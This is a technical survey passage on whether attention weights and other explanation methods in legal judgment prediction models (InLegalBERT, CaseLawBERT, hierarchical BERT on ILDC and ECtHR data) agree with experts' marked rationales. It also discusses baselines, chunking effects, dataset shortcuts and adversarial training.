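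Attention gives every token a weight, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off for which tokens count as important. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) uses the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles of the attention scores, and reports how many tokens above each cut-off lie inside the experts' markings. Using several cut-offs shows whether a result holds for only one of them.

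The table shows these measures for four sets of weights. For uniform attention, it gives the average result when the two highlighted chunks are picked at random.

| Attention weights | KL(q ‖ p) | Precision at 2 | Kendall's τ | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.50, 0.10, 0.30) | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| (0.01, 0.96, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24) | 0.75 | 0 | −0.89 | 0 |
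| Uniform | 0.71 | 0.5 | undefined | 0.17 |

The weights in the third row match the expert's markings better than those in the second when measured by KL divergence, even though the third row's two highest weights are both on chunks the expert left blank. The other measures favor the second row. KL divergence suits a study of how a model divides its attention over the whole document, but precision at k is more informative for a lawyer who sees only the darkest highlights.

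### Random choice and uniform attention

These scores are hard to interpret without a random baseline. A method that picks paragraphs at random has an expected precision equal to the share of paragraphs the expert marked. In the 50 ECtHR cases with gold rationales, that share averages 36%, and Chalkidis and colleagues measured a mean R-precision of 35.1% for random selection.

Santosh and colleagues tested their models on the same rationales. Their basic model for predicting alleged violations scored 39.07 for matching the paragraphs the expert marked, while random selection scored 36.65. The difference of 2.4 points is smaller than the standard error of either score, about 2.9, so it is weak evidence that the model's explanation matched the expert's markings better than chance. These scores come from integrated gradients, but attention can be compared with random selection in the same way.

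For measures that use the weights themselves, the baseline is uniform attention instead of random choice. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar et al., 2020) reports the total attention on important words alongside those words' share of the text, which equals the attention they would receive if it were uniform. Another program picked out the important words, but the same comparison works with expert markings. In the four-chunk example, the marked chunks receive 0.80 of the attention, compared with 0.50 under uniform attention.

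The uniform score also depends on how much the expert marked. In a judgment of 23 chunks, uniform attention has a KL divergence of 3.14 nats from an expert who marked text in only one chunk, but 0.83 from an expert whose marked tokens are spread evenly over ten. A model may therefore score better against one of the Indian experts than another only because the two marked different amounts of text. Reporting a uniform score for each expert would help separate this effect from real agreement, but Paul and Goyal do not report one for any expert.

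### A rule based on position

A model can also match an expert by learning where important passages usually are. In Indian judgments, the reasoning that leads to the decision tends to come near the end, and models trained on the ILDC tend to put most of their attention on the last chunks. A rule that gives more weight to later chunks might therefore agree fairly well with the experts without using the text.

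In the example, a position rule with fixed weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) has a KL divergence of 0.66 nats from the expert, slightly better than uniform attention. The model's attention has a divergence of 0.22 nats, which is 0.44 lower than the position rule's. This difference corresponds to what Bylinskii and colleagues call information gain, which measures how much better a model predicts than a position rule does.

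They needed such a rule because people tend to look at the centre of a photograph, whatever it shows. A map that favours the centre had a KL divergence of 1.24, against 2.09 for a uniform map. They also compared against the map from another photograph chosen at random. A legal version could take an expert's markings from one judgment and apply them to the same relative positions in another. If the model's attention matched the expert's markings no better than these borrowed ones did, the match could come entirely from position.

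Paul and Goyal do not report how well a rule based only on a passage's position would score. One model's higher score could therefore mean either that it recognises decisive passages more reliably or that it has learned more precisely where in a judgment they tend to be.

### A second expert

Santosh and colleagues describe agreement among several experts as "an intuitive upper bound" for a model, although a model can exceed it. ILDC-expert contains markings from five experts, so each expert can be scored against the other four.

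KL divergence is badly suited to this comparison. Suppose a second expert marked only the fourth chunk, as a lawyer who marks the bare minimum might. The divergence of this expert's markings from the first expert's is infinite, because the second expert marked nothing in a chunk that holds 60% of the first expert's marked tokens.

Bylinskii and colleagues ran into this problem when they used one person's gaze to predict everyone else's. Under KL divergence, this prediction scored 6.19, far worse than the uniform map's 2.09. Under correlation, it scored 0.53, better than the centre rule (0.38) and the uniform map (0). A researcher who used only KL divergence might conclude that one person's gaze is a poor predictor of where other people look.

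Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when a distribution contains zeros. In the example, it is 0.08 between the model and the first expert, and 0.27 between the two experts. Uniform attention scores 0.22, still slightly better than the second expert's 0.27, because it gives some weight to both marked chunks. Precision at k is hard to apply here because an expert who marked one chunk has not ranked the others.

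A second expert can also judge the selected passages directly. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), one expert picked out passages in ten ECtHR cases, five on Article 6 and five on Article 8. This expert read only the facts, but knew which article was at issue and that the court had found a violation. Two automatic methods also selected passages from each case, giving 30 sets in total. A second expert then judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to infer the violation.

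This procedure provides a human score for comparison with the automatic methods, and it does not require two lawyers to choose the same words. A selection can leave out some of the first expert's passages and still pass if the rest are enough. However, every result depends on one person's judgement of ten cases. Each new method also needs another round of expert work, whereas researchers can reuse a set of markings for any number of models.

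## Does pre-training on legal text bring attention closer to the experts?

Paul and Goyal found that further pre-training on Indian legal text brought attention closer to the passages that Indian experts had marked. The average divergence from the experts fell by about 3% for one model and 18% for another. This is weak evidence, because the 3% drop could easily be chance and the 18% drop came from a model that started unusually far from the experts. The comparison also leaves out general BERT, so it tests whether Indian legal text adds something to other legal text, not whether legal text works better than general text.

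Pre-training can affect pooling attention only indirectly, by adjusting BERT, which turns each chunk into a vector. The LSTM and the attention layer are trained later, during fine-tuning, using only each judgment's "accept" or "reject" label. If pre-training on Indian legal text gives BERT vectors that separate a court's conclusion more clearly from its account of the facts, the attention layer may learn to give conclusions more weight, but the training doesn't reward it for matching a lawyer's markings.

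### Five legal versions of BERT

Paul and Goyal's 5.4 million Indian documents amount to 27 GB of text and come from the Supreme Court, 26 high courts and two district courts, together with 1,113 Acts of the central government. Most of the cases date from 1950 to 2019, with far more from recent decades. The team removed stray characters left by digitisation, such as page numbers and rows of dashes in the middle of the text.

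They compared five models, all the size of BERT-base. A step is one update of the model's parameters.

| Model | Pre-training text | Total steps | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT | 350,000 European, UK and US legal documents | 1.0 million | LEGAL-BERT's |
| CaseLawBERT | 3.4 million US court decisions | 2.0 million | CaseLawBERT's |
| InLegalBERT | LEGAL-BERT's text, then the Indian documents | 1.3 million | LEGAL-BERT's |
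| InCaseLawBERT | CaseLawBERT's text, then the Indian documents | 2.3 million | CaseLawBERT's |
| CustomInLawBERT | Indian documents only | 0.7 million | Built from Indian text |

InLegalBERT and InCaseLawBERT were each pre-trained for 300,000 steps on Indian legal text, which took about 20 days on one graphics processor and covered the text roughly four times. CustomInLawBERT was trained from scratch, which took about 50 days. Its vocabulary is the same size as BERT's, but Paul and Goyal built it from a tenth of the Indian training text, where words such as "Shri" (Mr.) are common.

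Law-AI, the team's research group, lists 300,000 steps on its model page for CustomInLawBERT instead of the paper's 700,000. The paper's figure is probably right, since 700,000 steps would take about 47 days at the speed of the other two runs.

Paul and Goyal checked the pre-training itself by measuring perplexity on held-out Indian cases. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts hidden tokens better. InLegalBERT and InCaseLawBERT had lower perplexity than the models they started from, so the extra training did teach them the language of Indian judgments. Perplexity is harder to compare between models with different vocabularies, because they predict different units of text.

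### Prediction scores and divergence from each expert

Paul and Goyal then put each model into the same hierarchical design and fine-tuned it on the ILDC. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 for predicting the decision, followed by the KL divergence between the model's chunk attention and each expert's markings. A higher F1 and a lower divergence are better.

| Model | F1 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Average |
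|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.14 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LEGAL-BERT | 78.21 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 44.9 |
| CaseLawBERT | 82.38 | 55.2 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 50.9 |
| InLegalBERT | 83.09 | 44.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 43.6 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 82.77 | 40.7 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| CustomInLawBERT | 79.60 | 43.7 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 44.5 |

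Legal pre-training helps prediction. LEGAL-BERT scored seven points above general BERT, although its pre-training included no Indian documents. InLegalBERT scored almost five points higher still, and its lead over every other model is statistically significant. The divergences for BERT are missing, so we can't tell whether the step from general to legal text, which improved prediction the most, also changed attention the most.

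Paul and Goyal conclude that agreement with the experts increases with pre-training on Indian data. InCaseLawBERT's divergences are 5.0 to 14.5 points lower than CaseLawBERT's for all five experts, which supports this conclusion. InLegalBERT is closer than LEGAL-BERT to four of the experts but slightly further from Expert 5. Its average gain is only 1.2 points, and nearly half of that comes from Expert 1.

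InCaseLawBERT's gain is large in large part because CaseLawBERT scored poorly, averaging 50.9 while the other four models averaged between 41.6 and 44.9. CaseLawBERT may have attended to the wrong parts of the judgments, or it may have attended to the right parts but put nearly all its weight on one or two chunks, which KL divergence penalizes heavily if the expert marked others as well. Paul and Goyal do not report how concentrated each model's attention was, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is correct.

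CustomInLawBERT fits the conclusion least well. It was trained only on Indian legal text, yet its attention is further from Experts 2, 3 and 4 than LEGAL-BERT's, and its average is only 0.4 points better. It also had fewer training steps and a different vocabulary, so this result does not refute the conclusion, but it suggests that exposure to Indian text is not enough by itself.

More training of any kind might also explain the gains. InLegalBERT and InCaseLawBERT each had 300,000 more training steps than the models they started from, and no comparison model had the same number of extra steps on legal text from elsewhere. A general benefit from extra training is plausible, because InLegalBERT also beat LEGAL-BERT (an F1 of 61.5 against 60.0) at dividing UK Supreme Court judgments into parts such as facts and ruling, where familiarity with Indian legal terms should help little.

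### Better predictors are not always closer to the experts

Paul and Goyal see the lower divergences as consistent with the better predictions. Both measures improved after pre-training on Indian legal text, but by very different amounts.

| Change after Indian pre-training | F1 | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT to InLegalBERT | +4.9 | −1.2 |
| CaseLawBERT to InCaseLawBERT | +0.4 | −9.3 |

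The model whose predictions improved most showed little change in how closely its attention matched the experts, and the largest move towards the experts came with almost no improvement in prediction. InLegalBERT predicts best, but InCaseLawBERT's attention is closer to the experts. CaseLawBERT is third best at prediction, and its attention is furthest from the experts. Models for Swiss cases have shown a similar gap between accurate prediction and good explanation.

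Across the five legal models, the rank correlation between F1 and closeness to the experts is 0.6, but with only five models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in six.

Paul and Goyal point out that the two measures also come from different sets of documents. F1 covers the whole ILDC test set, and the divergences cover only the 56 judgments in ILDC-expert. Calculating accuracy on the same 56 judgments would make the comparison more direct, but each judgment would then shift accuracy by almost two percentage points.

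CaseLawBERT and InCaseLawBERT predict about equally well despite a nine-point difference in divergence. A model can apparently reach the right decision without giving most weight to the marked passages. The evidence in those passages may still reach the output through neighbouring chunks, which the LSTM mixes together, or through repetitions elsewhere in the judgment.

### How large a difference could be chance?

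Paul and Goyal report one divergence per model and expert, and don't report how much it varies over repeated runs. Fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed would produce somewhat different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such differences can be large on some datasets. The 1.2-point gain for InLegalBERT may be smaller than the difference between two runs of LEGAL-BERT.

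Repeated fine-tuning runs would have been feasible. One run on the ILDC took about 30 hours, so five runs of each of the five models would have taken about a month on one graphics processor, compared with the about three months of processor time already used for pre-training.

Comparing a model with five experts is not a substitute for repeated runs, because all of the model's scores come from the same attention weights on the same 56 judgments. If one run of LEGAL-BERT happened to put too little weight on the courts' conclusions, it would probably score worse against most of the experts. A result that holds for four of the five experts is therefore weaker support than one that holds in four of five independent trials.

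Paul and Goyal tested the differences in F1 for significance but not the differences in divergence. They could have used the same test for divergence, since each pair of models has 56 matched scores for every expert. It would also have shown whether a gain appears across many judgments or comes from a few.

A few judgments could easily account for InLegalBERT's whole gain. The scores are probably nats multiplied by 100. If so, a fall of 70 points on a single judgment would lower the average over 56 judgments by 1.25 points, slightly more than that gain. A difference that large is quite possible, since two models in the four-chunk example ranked the chunks identically but had divergences of 0.22 and 0.92 nats.

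The table also has no score for uniform attention. If LEGAL-BERT's 44.9 means 0.449 nats, uniform attention would do about as well when the expert's marked text is spread evenly over 15 of 23 chunks, and worse when it is spread evenly over fewer.

Attention in three of the five models diverges least from the markings of Expert 4, who marked a lot of text. This may reflect that amount more than real agreement. The table has no scores comparing the experts with each other, which would help to interpret the result.

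The public code does not show which scale Paul and Goyal used or whether they smoothed the distributions. The paper's code repository, Law-AI's *Pretraining InLegalBERT*, describes files for loading the documents and for defining and pre-training the model, but none for comparing attention with the experts.

Repeating the experiment with the sample code on CustomInLawBERT's model page would also produce largely meaningless output. The code splits the text with CustomInLawBERT's vocabulary but then loads InLegalBERT, and the same token number can stand for different words in the two models.

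### Different vocabularies, different chunks

The two models in each pair share a vocabulary, so chunk borders cannot explain the gain from Indian pre-training within either pair. Chunk borders can affect any comparison between the pairs, such as InCaseLawBERT's two-point advantage over InLegalBERT, and every comparison with CustomInLawBERT.

Suppose an expert marks only a 100-token passage near the end of a judgment, and a model gives the last two chunks weights of 0.3 and 0.6. If the passage lies entirely in the last chunk, the divergence is ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.51 nats. If the border between the two chunks cuts the passage in half, the divergence is

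0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) = 0.16

The weights and the marked words are the same in both cases, but the score differs by 0.35 nats, or 35 points on the scale that Paul and Goyal probably used. Such effects go in both directions and should partly cancel over 56 judgments. But the models are only one or two points apart, so even a small remainder would affect the comparison.

The vocabulary also determines how full the last chunk is. A judgment of 2,900 tokens fills 22 chunks of 128 and leaves 84 tokens for the last one. If another vocabulary splits the same text into 2,820 tokens, the last chunk has only 4. This difference matters because much of the decisive reasoning is near the end of the judgment.

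### When attention always picks the end

The master's thesis *Court Judgment Prediction and Explanation based on Transformers* (Curello, 2023) shows how much the last chunk of a judgment can matter. Curello used CaseLawBERT and LegalLSGBERT, a legal model that accepts longer inputs. Both processed the judgments in chunks of 512 tokens, with 100 tokens shared between neighbours. A recurrent network and a pooling attention layer combined the chunks. Curello took the full text of the chunk with the highest attention weight as the explanation and compared it with the markings of the five ILDC experts.

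In one Supreme Court case from the set, a displaced person from West Pakistan rented one floor of a building in Delhi and asked the authorities to transfer the property to him. One rule allowed this only for someone who occupied the whole building. Another rule covered shared buildings, but the government had repealed it before the authorities decided his claim. Curello's model divided the judgment into three chunks and gave them weights of 0.001, 0.784 and 0.215. The reasoning about the two rules ran across the last two chunks, so any single-chunk explanation left some of it out.

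Attention usually peaked on the last chunk, which was often short because Curello split each judgment into chunks starting from the beginning. The explanations from LegalLSGBERT averaged only 185 tokens. In about 3% of the 1,517 test judgments, the second-to-last chunk had the highest weight instead, typically because the last one was much shorter.

Curello then split the judgments into chunks starting from the end, so that the last chunk was always full. The table compares both versions with occlusion, which hides parts of the text and measures how the prediction changes. The occlusion explanations consist of the top 40% of sentences. XLNet is the general language model that Malik and colleagues used for their explanations. All scores are averages over the five experts, and higher scores mean more overlap with their markings.

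| Explanation | Jaccard similarity | Overlap-Min | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, cut from the beginning, LegalLSGBERT | 0.187 | 0.765 | 0.269 |
| Attention, cut from the beginning, CaseLawBERT | 0.226 | 0.771 | 0.322 |
| Attention, cut from the end, LegalLSGBERT | 0.320 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| Attention, cut from the end, CaseLawBERT | 0.323 | 0.743 | 0.444 |
| Occlusion, XLNet | 0.324 | 0.719 | 0.424 |
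| Occlusion, LegalLSGBERT | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.466 |
| Occlusion, CaseLawBERT | 0.325 | 0.663 | 0.474 |

Moving the chunk borders so that both models had a full last chunk raised ROUGE-L by 0.167 for LegalLSGBERT and 0.122 for CaseLawBERT. This reduced CaseLawBERT's lead from 0.053, when the chunks started from the beginning, to 0.008. Most of the original gap therefore came from where the chunks ended, rather than from CaseLawBERT's pre-training teaching it to attend to better passages.

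With the new borders, the last chunk had the highest weight in every test judgment, so the attention explanation was always the last 512 tokens. Anyone could select those without a model. The small remaining difference between the two models probably comes from their vocabularies, since 512 tokens cover slightly different amounts of text in each.

Curello's scores therefore measure how well a simple position rule matches the Indian experts. The rule does surprisingly well, since highlighting the end of the judgment gives almost the same Jaccard similarity as Malik and colleagues' occlusion method and a slightly higher ROUGE-L.

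Paul and Goyal's models may match the experts for the same reason. KL divergence compares whole attention distributions, so it can detect differences that Curello's single-chunk comparison cannot, but it does not show whether those differences come from the text's content or its position.

Curello's weights also raise a doubt about the probable scale of Paul and Goyal's scores. If an expert had marked the same amount of text in each chunk of the Delhi case, the markings would diverge from the weights of 0.001, 0.784 and 0.215 by about 1.8 nats. For the averages to be 0.42 to 0.51 nats, attention would have to be spread much more evenly, the markings would have to fall mostly where the attention does, or some smoothing would have to be applied.

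### Experts and models read different texts

Curello also found that the experts read the original documents, while the models received altered text. The software that prepared the ILDC had expanded abbreviations, turning "no." into "number" and "co." into "company", even inside other words. The models therefore received "cannumber" for "cannot" and "companypensation" for "compensation".

More seriously, the experts' version contained extra sentences, usually at the end. They were highly relevant to the decision, and the experts almost always marked them. No explanation method could have selected these sentences, because they were missing from the model's input.

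Curello corrected the 56 documents and recalculated the scores. For LegalLSGBERT with chunks cut from the end, ROUGE-L rose from 0.436 to 0.507 and Jaccard similarity from 0.320 to 0.377. Correcting the documents made far more difference than switching between the two legal models.

Paul and Goyal do not mention this problem. If they located the experts' markings in the models' version of the text, some may have been missing or in the wrong place. Such errors would affect all five models, so they are unlikely to explain InCaseLawBERT's large improvement over CaseLawBERT. But they would add noise at the end of the judgment, where the models place most of their attention.

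### Legal and general models on Indian judgments

Curello, like Paul and Goyal, found that models pre-trained on legal text predicted better. In the hierarchical design, the general model RoBERTa reached an F1 of 72.6, while LEGAL-BERT reached 78.9, CaseLawBERT 81.1 and LegalLSGBERT 82.1. But Curello used only the two best legal models for the attention explanations, so again we can't compare them with a general model's.

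The occlusion scores offer an indirect comparison. Both legal models had a higher ROUGE-L than XLNet, but nearly the same Jaccard similarity and a lower Overlap-Min. XLNet's scores come from Malik and colleagues' original study, so other differences between the systems may also have affected the results. These scores are at most mixed evidence that legal pre-training improves agreement with experts, and they do not measure attention.

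Benedetto, who co-supervised Curello's thesis, had worked on the same task with Koudounas and other colleagues. Their paper, *PoliToHFI at SemEval-2023 Task 6* (2023), describes their entry in a competition where teams predicted Indian court decisions and selected sentences to explain them. They compared LEGAL-BERT with three general models: two sizes of RoBERTa, and Longformer, which accepts long inputs. Legal pre-training was not always an advantage over a bigger general model. LEGAL-BERT predicted best when the training cases included judgments with several different decisions, but the larger RoBERTa did best on cases with a single decision.

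Benedetto and colleagues explained their system's predictions by scoring sentences in three ways: by the gradient, by the gradient multiplied by the input, and by leaving each sentence out. These explanations do not use attention weights. The system contains attention layers, but it then averages the sentence vectors, so it has no pooling attention. They applied these methods to only one system, so the results do not show whether a legal model's explanations are closer to the experts' than a general model's.

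On the 50 expert-marked test judgments, the top 40% of sentences by gradient had a Jaccard similarity of 0.117 with the experts' markings, and selecting 25% raised it slightly to 0.122. The same system had an F1 of only 45.25 for predicting the decisions in these cases, so many of its explanations probably supported a wrong prediction. This may partly explain the low overlap.

The team also tried to improve the explanations by giving more weight to sentences that mention legal entities such as statutes, courts and earlier cases. A sentence's score e becomes e × (1 + βn), where n is the proportion of legal entities in the sentence and β sets the strength of the boost. The boost made almost no difference in the competition. In *Boosting court judgment prediction and explanation using legal entities*, Benedetto, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) later found that it greatly helped the two gradient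 methods when the model received the original, unmasked text.

A boost of this kind changes the sentence scores after the model has made its prediction, using a separate program's estimate of which sentences are legally important. It can therefore raise agreement with lawyers without revealing anything more about how the model reached its answer.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Legal Document Processing through Natural Language Understanding and Generation techniques*, Benedetto (2025) concludes that named entities and specialised pre-training improve the performance and explainability of legal models. The thesis's explanation experiments also use gradients and leave-one-out scores, so this conclusion does not carry over to attention weights.

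Another team in the 2023 competition, Rusnachenko, Markchom and Liang (2023), did use attention. In *nclu_team at SemEval-2023 Task 6*, they selected explanatory sentences using the attention in a convolutional network and the self-attention of language models. Their predictions improved by 2.1% across all models when the end of each document was processed first. Removing uninformative sentences improved the convolutional network's explanations by 4%. Both steps change which text the model works with, and neither depends on legal pre-training.

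Rusnachenko and colleagues came third of eleven teams for explanation but eighth for prediction. Benedetto's team came fifth for explanation and fourth for prediction. The systems differed in too many ways for these rankings to show that attention was the better method, but here too the more accurate predictor did not match the experts more closely.

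## Do other methods of explaining legal models agree better with experts?

When attention weights fall on passages that experts did not mark, either the weights don't reflect what the model used, or the model used text that lawyers consider irrelevant. Other explanation methods help distinguish these possibilities. If a method that measures each passage's effect on the prediction also gives results that differ from the experts' markings, the second possibility is more likely. Studies of European, Indian and Swiss cases have found that other methods also match expert markings poorly, often only slightly better than chance. Tests that change the input show that some models do rely on legally irrelevant details.

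### Three methods on one invented case

Most of the legal results come from integrated gradients, occlusion and hard attention. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method starts from a blank baseline x′, often a text made up of padding tokens, and moves in small steps to the real input x. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

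Here f is the model's output for the class being explained, and t runs from 0 at the blank baseline to 1 at the real text. The integral is the average gradient between the two, which software approximates with a limited number of steps. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the real text and the baseline.

Occlusion removes a passage and measures how far the output falls. In hard attention, the model learns to select some paragraphs and makes its prediction from those alone.

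Suppose a case has three factual paragraphs. Paragraph 1 gives the applicant's date of birth, paragraph 2 reports a beating by police officers, and paragraph 3 says a medical examination found bruises. Either of the last two is enough for the model to predict an Article 3 complaint, so the model's score is f = min(1, x₂ + x₃), where xᵢ is 1 if paragraph i is present and 0 if it is missing. An expert marks paragraphs 2 and 3 as important.

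| Method | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one paragraph at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard attention, one paragraph allowed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plain gradient is zero because the score is already at its maximum. Occlusion also gives zero, because when one paragraph is removed, the other keeps the score at 1. It would find the evidence only by removing both paragraphs at once. Integrated gradients gives each paragraph 0.5, since the score rises during the first half of the path and then stays level. Hard attention could just as well have selected paragraph 3. A method can therefore disagree with the expert even when the model uses the right evidence, and this is likely to happen often because court files are repetitive.

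Integrated gradients also has weaknesses. It runs the model on inputs partway between the blank text and the real one, which are unlike anything in the training data, and its scores can change if a different baseline replaces the blank text.

Researchers can check one explanation method against another. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) predicts the outcomes of court cases from clerks' notes and structured records. Integrated gradients gave the notes an average score of 110.7, compared with 42.0 for the case data and 18.8 for prior charges. The notes were also the main source of the predictions in ablation tests, which remove one kind of input at a time. However, two methods that agree on which kind of input matters most can still pick different sentences.

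### Hard attention on ECtHR cases

Chalkidis and colleagues built hard attention into the model they tested on the 50 ECtHR cases with gold rationales. It predicts which articles the applicant invoked, in these steps:

1. A small version of LEGAL-BERT turns each factual paragraph into a vector.
2. Two further transformer layers let the paragraphs exchange information.
3. Separate layers then produce two new vectors for each paragraph, one for selection and one, kᵢ, for prediction.
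4. The selection vector gives a score aᵢ between 0 and 1. The model scores each paragraph independently, so these scores need not sum to 1 as pooling weights do.
5. If aᵢ is above 0.5, the model sets zᵢ to 1 and keeps the paragraph. Otherwise it sets zᵢ to 0.
6. The model multiplies each kᵢ by zᵢ and takes the largest value at each position, which gives one vector for the case.
7. An output layer computes a probability for each article.

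The cut-off in step 5 would normally block training, because a tiny change in aᵢ usually does not change zᵢ. So the researchers passed the gradient straight to aᵢ, as if there were no cut-off.

Without further constraints, the model selected about 90% of the paragraphs in the development cases, which explains very little. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore tested several regularizers, which are penalties added to the loss that training minimises. The sparsity penalty is

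|T − (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ|

where N is the number of paragraphs and T is the share the model should select. They set T to 0.3, the average share in the silver rationales. A continuity penalty, (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|, favours paragraphs that stand next to each other. It suits word highlights but not numbered facts. In *K.I. v. Russia*, for example, the facts about detention are in paragraphs 9, 11, 13 and 20. Even a weak continuity penalty lowered agreement with the silver rationales from 39.0 to 34.1 on the development cases, so they dropped it.

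The comprehensiveness penalty discourages the model from leaving useful evidence behind. In its original form it is

max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0)

where L is the prediction loss with the selected paragraphs and Lᶜ is the loss with the leftover ones. The penalty disappears only if the leftover paragraphs predict worse by at least the margin h. In the invented case, a model that selected only the beating would incur it, because the medical examination predicts Article 3 equally well. Chalkidis and colleagues also tried a version that makes the document vectors from the two sets of paragraphs as different as possible.

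A selection can do better than the paragraphs left out and still not be the best one, for example if it contains only two of three relevant paragraphs. The researchers therefore introduced a singularity penalty, which compares the selection with a random one of about the permitted size. The penalty counts for less when the two selections overlap.

The table gives the mean R-precision of each version, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

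| Method | Gold rationales | Silver rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 35.1 ± 1.7 | 30.2 ± 1.1 |
| Sparsity only | 51.9 ± 5.7 | 43.1 ± 6.5 |
| Sparsity and original comprehensiveness | 48.9 ± 6.5 | 41.0 ± 5.1 |
| Sparsity and document-vector comprehensiveness | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 43.0 ± 1.5 |
| Sparsity and singularity | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 45.1 ± 2.1 |
| Training on silver rationales | 51.4 ± 6.7 | 43.1 ± 5.0 |

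Every version scored well above chance. The singularity penalty did best, but its lead of 1.7 points over sparsity alone is smaller than the variation between runs. Training the model directly on silver rationales did not help.

The 30% target also lowers the model's score, because the expert marked 36% of the paragraphs on average. In *Knezevic v. Croatia*, the expert marked 10 of the 15 facts and the model selected 5, so it could find at most half of the expert's choices.

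Chalkidis and colleagues also measured faithfulness. The version with the singularity penalty had a micro-F1 of 72.8 with all paragraphs, 70.5 with only the selected ones and 55.9 with only the rest, compared with 30.8 for random guessing. The selected paragraphs were therefore nearly sufficient, but the model could still make many correct predictions from the others. Some of that 55.9 may come from the selected paragraphs, because step 2 mixes information between paragraphs before the selection.

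Several errors suggest that the model responded to topics rather than to legal arguments. In *Kaimova and Others v. Russia*, two paragraphs indicate that the applicant's health was at risk and that the authorities ignored this. The model missed both and selected a paragraph in which the authorities provided medication. In *Brajovic and Others v. Montenegro*, the complaint concerned how long the courts took to reach a verdict, which a reader can work out by comparing the first trial with the later ones. The model instead favoured paragraphs that mention higher courts.

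These errors are hard to attribute to the explanation method, because the output layer receives only the selected paragraphs. But that layer may ignore some of them, so the selection is a more reliable guide to which paragraphs it could use than to which ones determined the prediction.

### Shortcuts in the ECtHR data

Santosh and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a different model on the same 50 cases and found much weaker agreement. When the model predicted which articles the court had found violated, an average of 40.1% of its top paragraphs matched the expert's, compared with 36.7% for randomly chosen paragraphs.

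They suspected that their models relied on shortcuts, which are details that help predict the label in a dataset but have no legal bearing on the case. The clearest ones were in the 2019 ECtHR dataset, where the task is to predict whether the court found any violation. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, 2,608 were inadmissible. In these cases, the court rejected the application on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline or a failure to use the remedies available in the applicant's own country, without deciding whether the state had breached the Convention.

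The court also formats these decisions differently. In nearly all inadmissible cases, the facts open with a standard sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, this information is in an earlier section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. This gives a model two easy clues:

- **Paragraph numbers.** The procedure section uses up the first few numbers, so the facts of admissible cases start at a higher one. The first number averages 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in non-violation cases.
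- **The word "represented".** It appears in 68% of the non-violation cases and 17% of the violation cases. Santosh and colleagues at one point link the word to violations, but their own counts show the opposite.

To test the first clue, they took a model trained on the original texts and removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases. Its macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2, although the cases still contained every fact. Part of the fall could be due to the unfamiliar format, but a model that relied on the facts should have scored much higher. A new model trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the numbers were not needed for a high score, though that model could still use other shortcuts.

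The researchers tested the second clue by inserting "represented" into the facts of cases where the court had found a violation. Adding the word flipped the models' predictions, though the researchers do not report how often.

Hierarchical BERT's score of 82.0 in the 2019 study comes from the same dataset, so it may partly reflect these differences in format. The differences might also explain why the study's heatmap shows a high weight on an opening fact that seemed irrelevant. If the network had learned to check how the facts begin, the weight was faithful even though it looked wrong. This is only a guess, because the 2019 study did not test it.

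To predict individual articles, Santosh and colleagues used LexGLUE, a newer collection that contains only admissible cases. Applicants alleged a breach of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of the training cases, and the court found a violation in 85% of those. This allows a different shortcut, because a model can do well on Article 6 by recognising that a case is about court proceedings, without using the facts that show whether the proceedings were fair.

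### Removing shortcuts with adversarial training

To find the misleading words, Santosh and colleagues trained small decision trees, which classify a case by checking whether a few particular words are present. They removed the words the trees had used, trained new trees and repeated the process. An ECtHR expert then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and irrelevant. For the 2019 dataset, the irrelevant words included "represented", "lawyer" and "practising". Sorting words takes an expert far less time than marking passages across many cases.

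They then used adversarial training, in which parts of a network have opposing goals. The main network F turns a text x into a document vector, and a classifier C predicts the outcome y from it. Additional networks, called discriminators, try to predict the distracting details from the same vector. One predicts the country, another the length of the text, and a third which of the listed words are present. Each discriminator Dₖ learns to do this as well as it can, while F and C minimise

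L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

L is the prediction loss, yₖ is the distracting detail and λₖ is its weight. Because of the minus sign, F is trained to make the discriminators less accurate, so it learns vectors from which the country, length and listed words are hard to recover.

A gradient reversal layer between F and each discriminator does this in a single training run. It passes the document vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Suppose the discriminator's loss has a gradient of 0.2 for one number in the vector, and λ is 0.5. F then receives −0.1, which pushes that number in the direction that makes the detail harder to predict.

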